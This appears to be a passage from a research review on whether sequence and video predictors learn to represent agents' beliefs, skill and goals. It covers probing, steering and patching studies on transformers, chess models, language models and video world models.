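With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs they had not used to fit the map. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal collapsed to a single spot.

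For Mess3, however, the ideal belief and the probabilities of the next symbol are closely tied, so the fractal might reflect only the network's next prediction. Another process separates the two. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer has to remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the researchers had fitted the map to them.

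An agent's goal often resembles that first bit. While the agent moves down a corridor that leads to both objects, the next frame is the same whichever object it wants. Shai and colleagues show that a network trained to predict one step ahead can still keep a distinction that matters only later. This goes beyond the ideal-predictor argument, which covers a network's predictions but not its representations. But in the processes they studied, the hidden state affects the output every few symbols, whereas a goal may affect only a handful of frames in a video.

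Later work extended the result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention can carry out a constrained version of the belief updating. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when sequences have several independent hidden causes, transformers represent each one separately.

Ehrlich and colleagues also intervened on the separate records that their networks kept for each interacting automaton. When they replaced one automaton's record with one from a different sequence, the network's predictions changed almost exactly as an ideal observer's would, closing about 98% of the gap. Tracking the automata separately also takes far fewer dimensions than a single joint belief, 40 rather than 59,048 for five automata in one set-up.

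That saving is a reason to expect predictors to divide the world into units such as agents. But Ehrlich and colleagues proved that *any* joint process can be described as two automata influencing each other, so being able to divide a process this way does not show that it contains real agents. The saving can also disappear when the observer misses part of what happens. In one experiment, an ideal observer needed 8 dimensions when it saw both automata's outputs and about 22 when it saw only one automaton's, and the trained networks' representations also grew.

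### A chess player's skill

Chess games come from real agents. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks learned only to predict the next character, without being given the rules. The larger one still made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activity with 99.6% accuracy.

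Karvonen then probed for the players' skill, measured by their Elo ratings. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size. So the moves contain a good deal of information about skill, but training made skill much easier to detect in the network.

To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference as a steering direction. The network then played thousands of games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level.

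| Starting position | No steering (% won) | Towards high skill (% won) | Towards low skill (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The drops in playing strength are weaker evidence than the gains, because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse but would hardly make it play better. The network still made legal moves over 98% of the time, which counts somewhat against damage. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network predicts the moves of weak players, since only weak players reach such positions. If so, steering towards high skill would correct the network's low estimate of the players' skill.

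A beginner and a grandmaster can move differently from the same position, so a predictor does better if it estimates the player's skill. In the noisy-rational rule from inverse planning, skill corresponds roughly to β, the agent's reliability. The network had therefore learned something like the difference between careful and careless agents, which BIB's background training leaves out.

But a player's skill is different from their goal. Nearly all chess players want to win, so the network could predict moves without inferring a particular player's goal. Training on a mixture of ordinary games and games in which one player is secretly trying to lose could change that. A probe for the player's goal would then have to distinguish deliberate blunders from incompetent ones.

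### Goals that nobody labelled

The most direct evidence about goals comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on the movements of agents in a small grid with eight coloured cells. Each agent had to visit certain colours in a set order, and the network learned to predict the agent's next action and what the agent would observe. The training data contained no goals or rewards. The colours were in new places in every episode, so a goal could only be a colour, not a location.

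In this world, an agent's goal is one of four pairs of colours to visit in succession. Linear probes identified the agent's current pair about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. Some errors are unavoidable because an agent's first steps towards a goal reveal little about which pair it is pursuing. As the agent kept moving, the probes assigned a higher probability to the correct pair.

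The researchers also trained a small adjustment to the network's activity for each goal, without changing its weights. When they switched these adjustments on in the right order, the network guided an agent through courses that were longer than any in its training and combined the goals in new ways. The adjustments worked best in the middle layers, even though probes could still read the goals from later ones, perhaps because the network had already turned the goal into a next step by then.

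The researchers used labelled goals to train the adjustments, so the adjustments may have added something that the network lacked. A further experiment makes this less likely. A second network learned to steer the first without labels, and it switched between adjustments at almost exactly the moments when the agent's goal changed. It did not learn this when the two networks trained together from the start, so training the first network to predict behaviour beforehand seems to have been essential. In a version with a simulated four-legged robot, forcing an adjustment that meant "go to blue" modestly raised the share of successful trips to blue, from 23% to 36%.

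This generic predictor came to represent goals that nobody had labelled. It represented only an agent's current destination, and the infants' goal expectation requires more than that. The network's agents had no lasting preferences, and the colours never swapped places after a choice. The network also received a symbolic map that marked the agent, so it did not have to find one.

### Writers and characters in language models

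Language models predict text, most of it written by people with beliefs and aims. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting the next word will sometimes infer parts of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer, or of characters the text mentions, and that these inferences then shape the text it produces.

Andreas illustrated the argument by training a small recurrent network on a toy encyclopedia with three kinds of authors. Some believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both. The training data consisted of 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no indication of who had written what. After five statements, a linear probe could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting activity to the average for one kind of author made it produce that author's statements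 89% of the time.

Andreas also cites earlier studies of real models, but the evidence is weaker for desires than for beliefs or intentions. It comes from an experiment in which models answered truthfully 58% of the time, instead of 38%, when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. The researchers did not examine the models' internal activity. Andreas describes the findings as covering only "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions.

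Since then, most research has been about beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about a barista, Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. Zhu and colleagues probed the attention heads of the language model Mistral-7B. These are the components that move information between words. Many heads carried information about what was really in the pitcher. A smaller group in the middle layers also carried information about what Noor believed, and probes could identify her belief from these heads with over 80% accuracy.

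Steering these heads towards "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised the model's accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while steering in random directions made no difference. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories where it got both versions right still rose from 31% to 58%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. In that model, steering seems mainly to have replaced errors about false beliefs with errors about true ones.

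*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains more of the mechanism. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The models studied label each character, container and drink by its order of mention, and store the labels that belong together in the same place. To answer, a model looks up the label of the right drink and then uses that label to find the word for the drink.

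Prakash and colleagues ran a patching experiment on Llama-3-70B that supports this account. If the right answer was "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second, copying activity from the middle layers of the second story into the first made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the first story. The copied activity must have encoded something like "the drink mentioned first" rather than "tea". Copying activity from later layers made the model answer "tea".

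These models do keep separate records for different characters, but the records may have little to do with minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with outdated photographs and with computer code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes. Largely the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B responded to all three. A steering direction derived from the photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from beliefs did.

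So the model may have learned a general notion of an outdated record. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they did not test desires or intentions. Either way, the result would not settle whether language models represent goals.

Little comparable work exists on goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reads a goal's location and planned moves from a language model's internal activity, but the goal is the model's own, not another agent's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the behavioural evidence on theory of mind as extensive and the evidence from internal activity as sparse.

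### Physics inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output.

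The largest VideoMAEv2 model showed a similar rise, although VideoMAEv2 had done only slightly better than untrained networks when Garrido and colleagues measured its surprise. The two results are compatible because the probes learned from labelled examples of impossible events. A model's activity can contain enough information to recognise such an event even if that information has little effect on the model's own predictions. A model that fails a surprise test about goals might likewise contain information about the agent's goal.

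Joseph and colleagues also made videos of a rolling ball to see how the models represent motion. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the layers where impossible events became recognisable. The parts of the activity that carried direction were almost unrelated to those that distinguished possible from impossible events, which suggests that the models do not use direction to judge what is possible. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions, and changing it required adjusting many of them together. The models evidently do not represent physics with a small set of variables, as a physics engine does.

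No comparable study of agents in video models seems to exist. If goals are represented like direction, a search for a single "goal" vector could miss them. Researchers could start with clips in which a hand chooses one of two toys, and train a probe to identify the chosen toy. Each toy should appear equally often on each side, so that the probe cannot rely on position. If the probe is just as confident when only one toy is present, it is probably detecting contact rather than preference.

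Patching could then show whether the model uses this information. Suppose the hand chose toy A on the left, and the toys have since swapped places. Researchers replace the activity that the probe reads with the corresponding activity from a clip in which the hand chose toy B, also on the left. A model that represents the chosen toy should now predict a reach to the left, where B is, instead of to the right. A model that represents only the place should predict a reach to the left both before and after the patch.

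### Do different models form matching representations?

If "agent" is a natural abstraction, independently trained models should not only represent goals but do so in ways that correspond. Research on correspondence between models mostly concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world. To test this, researchers often give two models the same inputs and find each input's *k* nearest neighbours, the inputs that produce the most similar activity:

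overlap = (neighbours the two models have in common) / *k*

Two models can have a high overlap even if their individual numbers look nothing alike.

The evidence for convergence is weaker than it first seemed. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that model size and the way researchers combine layers can inflate similarity scores. After correction, larger models still shared more neighbours, but measures of the overall arrangement of their representations no longer showed much of a trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove such a trend, so they consider wider convergence an open question.

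*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes much of the similarity between language models to shared architecture rather than learning. On one measure of overall similarity, untrained models scored 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612. A match between how two trained models represent agents would therefore mean little without the score for untrained models.

None of these studies examines agents separately, and two models could share many neighbours just because both group scenes by colour and layout. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that there is little research even on whether models converge in how they represent the effects of actions.

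There is limited evidence that different models handle agents in similar ways. The Google researchers could steer both a transformer in the grid and a different type of network controlling the robot. Prakash and colleagues found their lookup mechanism in three models from two families, and Sahin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen and Gemma. These are similarities in how the models work, and none of these studies showed that one model's representation of an agent corresponds to another's. The language models had also all learned from human writing.

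For a more direct test, researchers could train networks with different architectures on scenes in which objects often change places. They could fit a linear map from one network's activity to another's using scenes where agents choose between certain objects, then test the map on scenes with different objects. In the test, they would use the map to translate the first network's goal representation and steer the second network with the result. If the two networks' goal representations match, the second network should now predict a different destination for the agent. Success would be good evidence of such a match, provided that the same procedure failed with untrained networks. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a natural latent in one model can be worked out from the other model's variables, not that a linear map is enough to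 do it.
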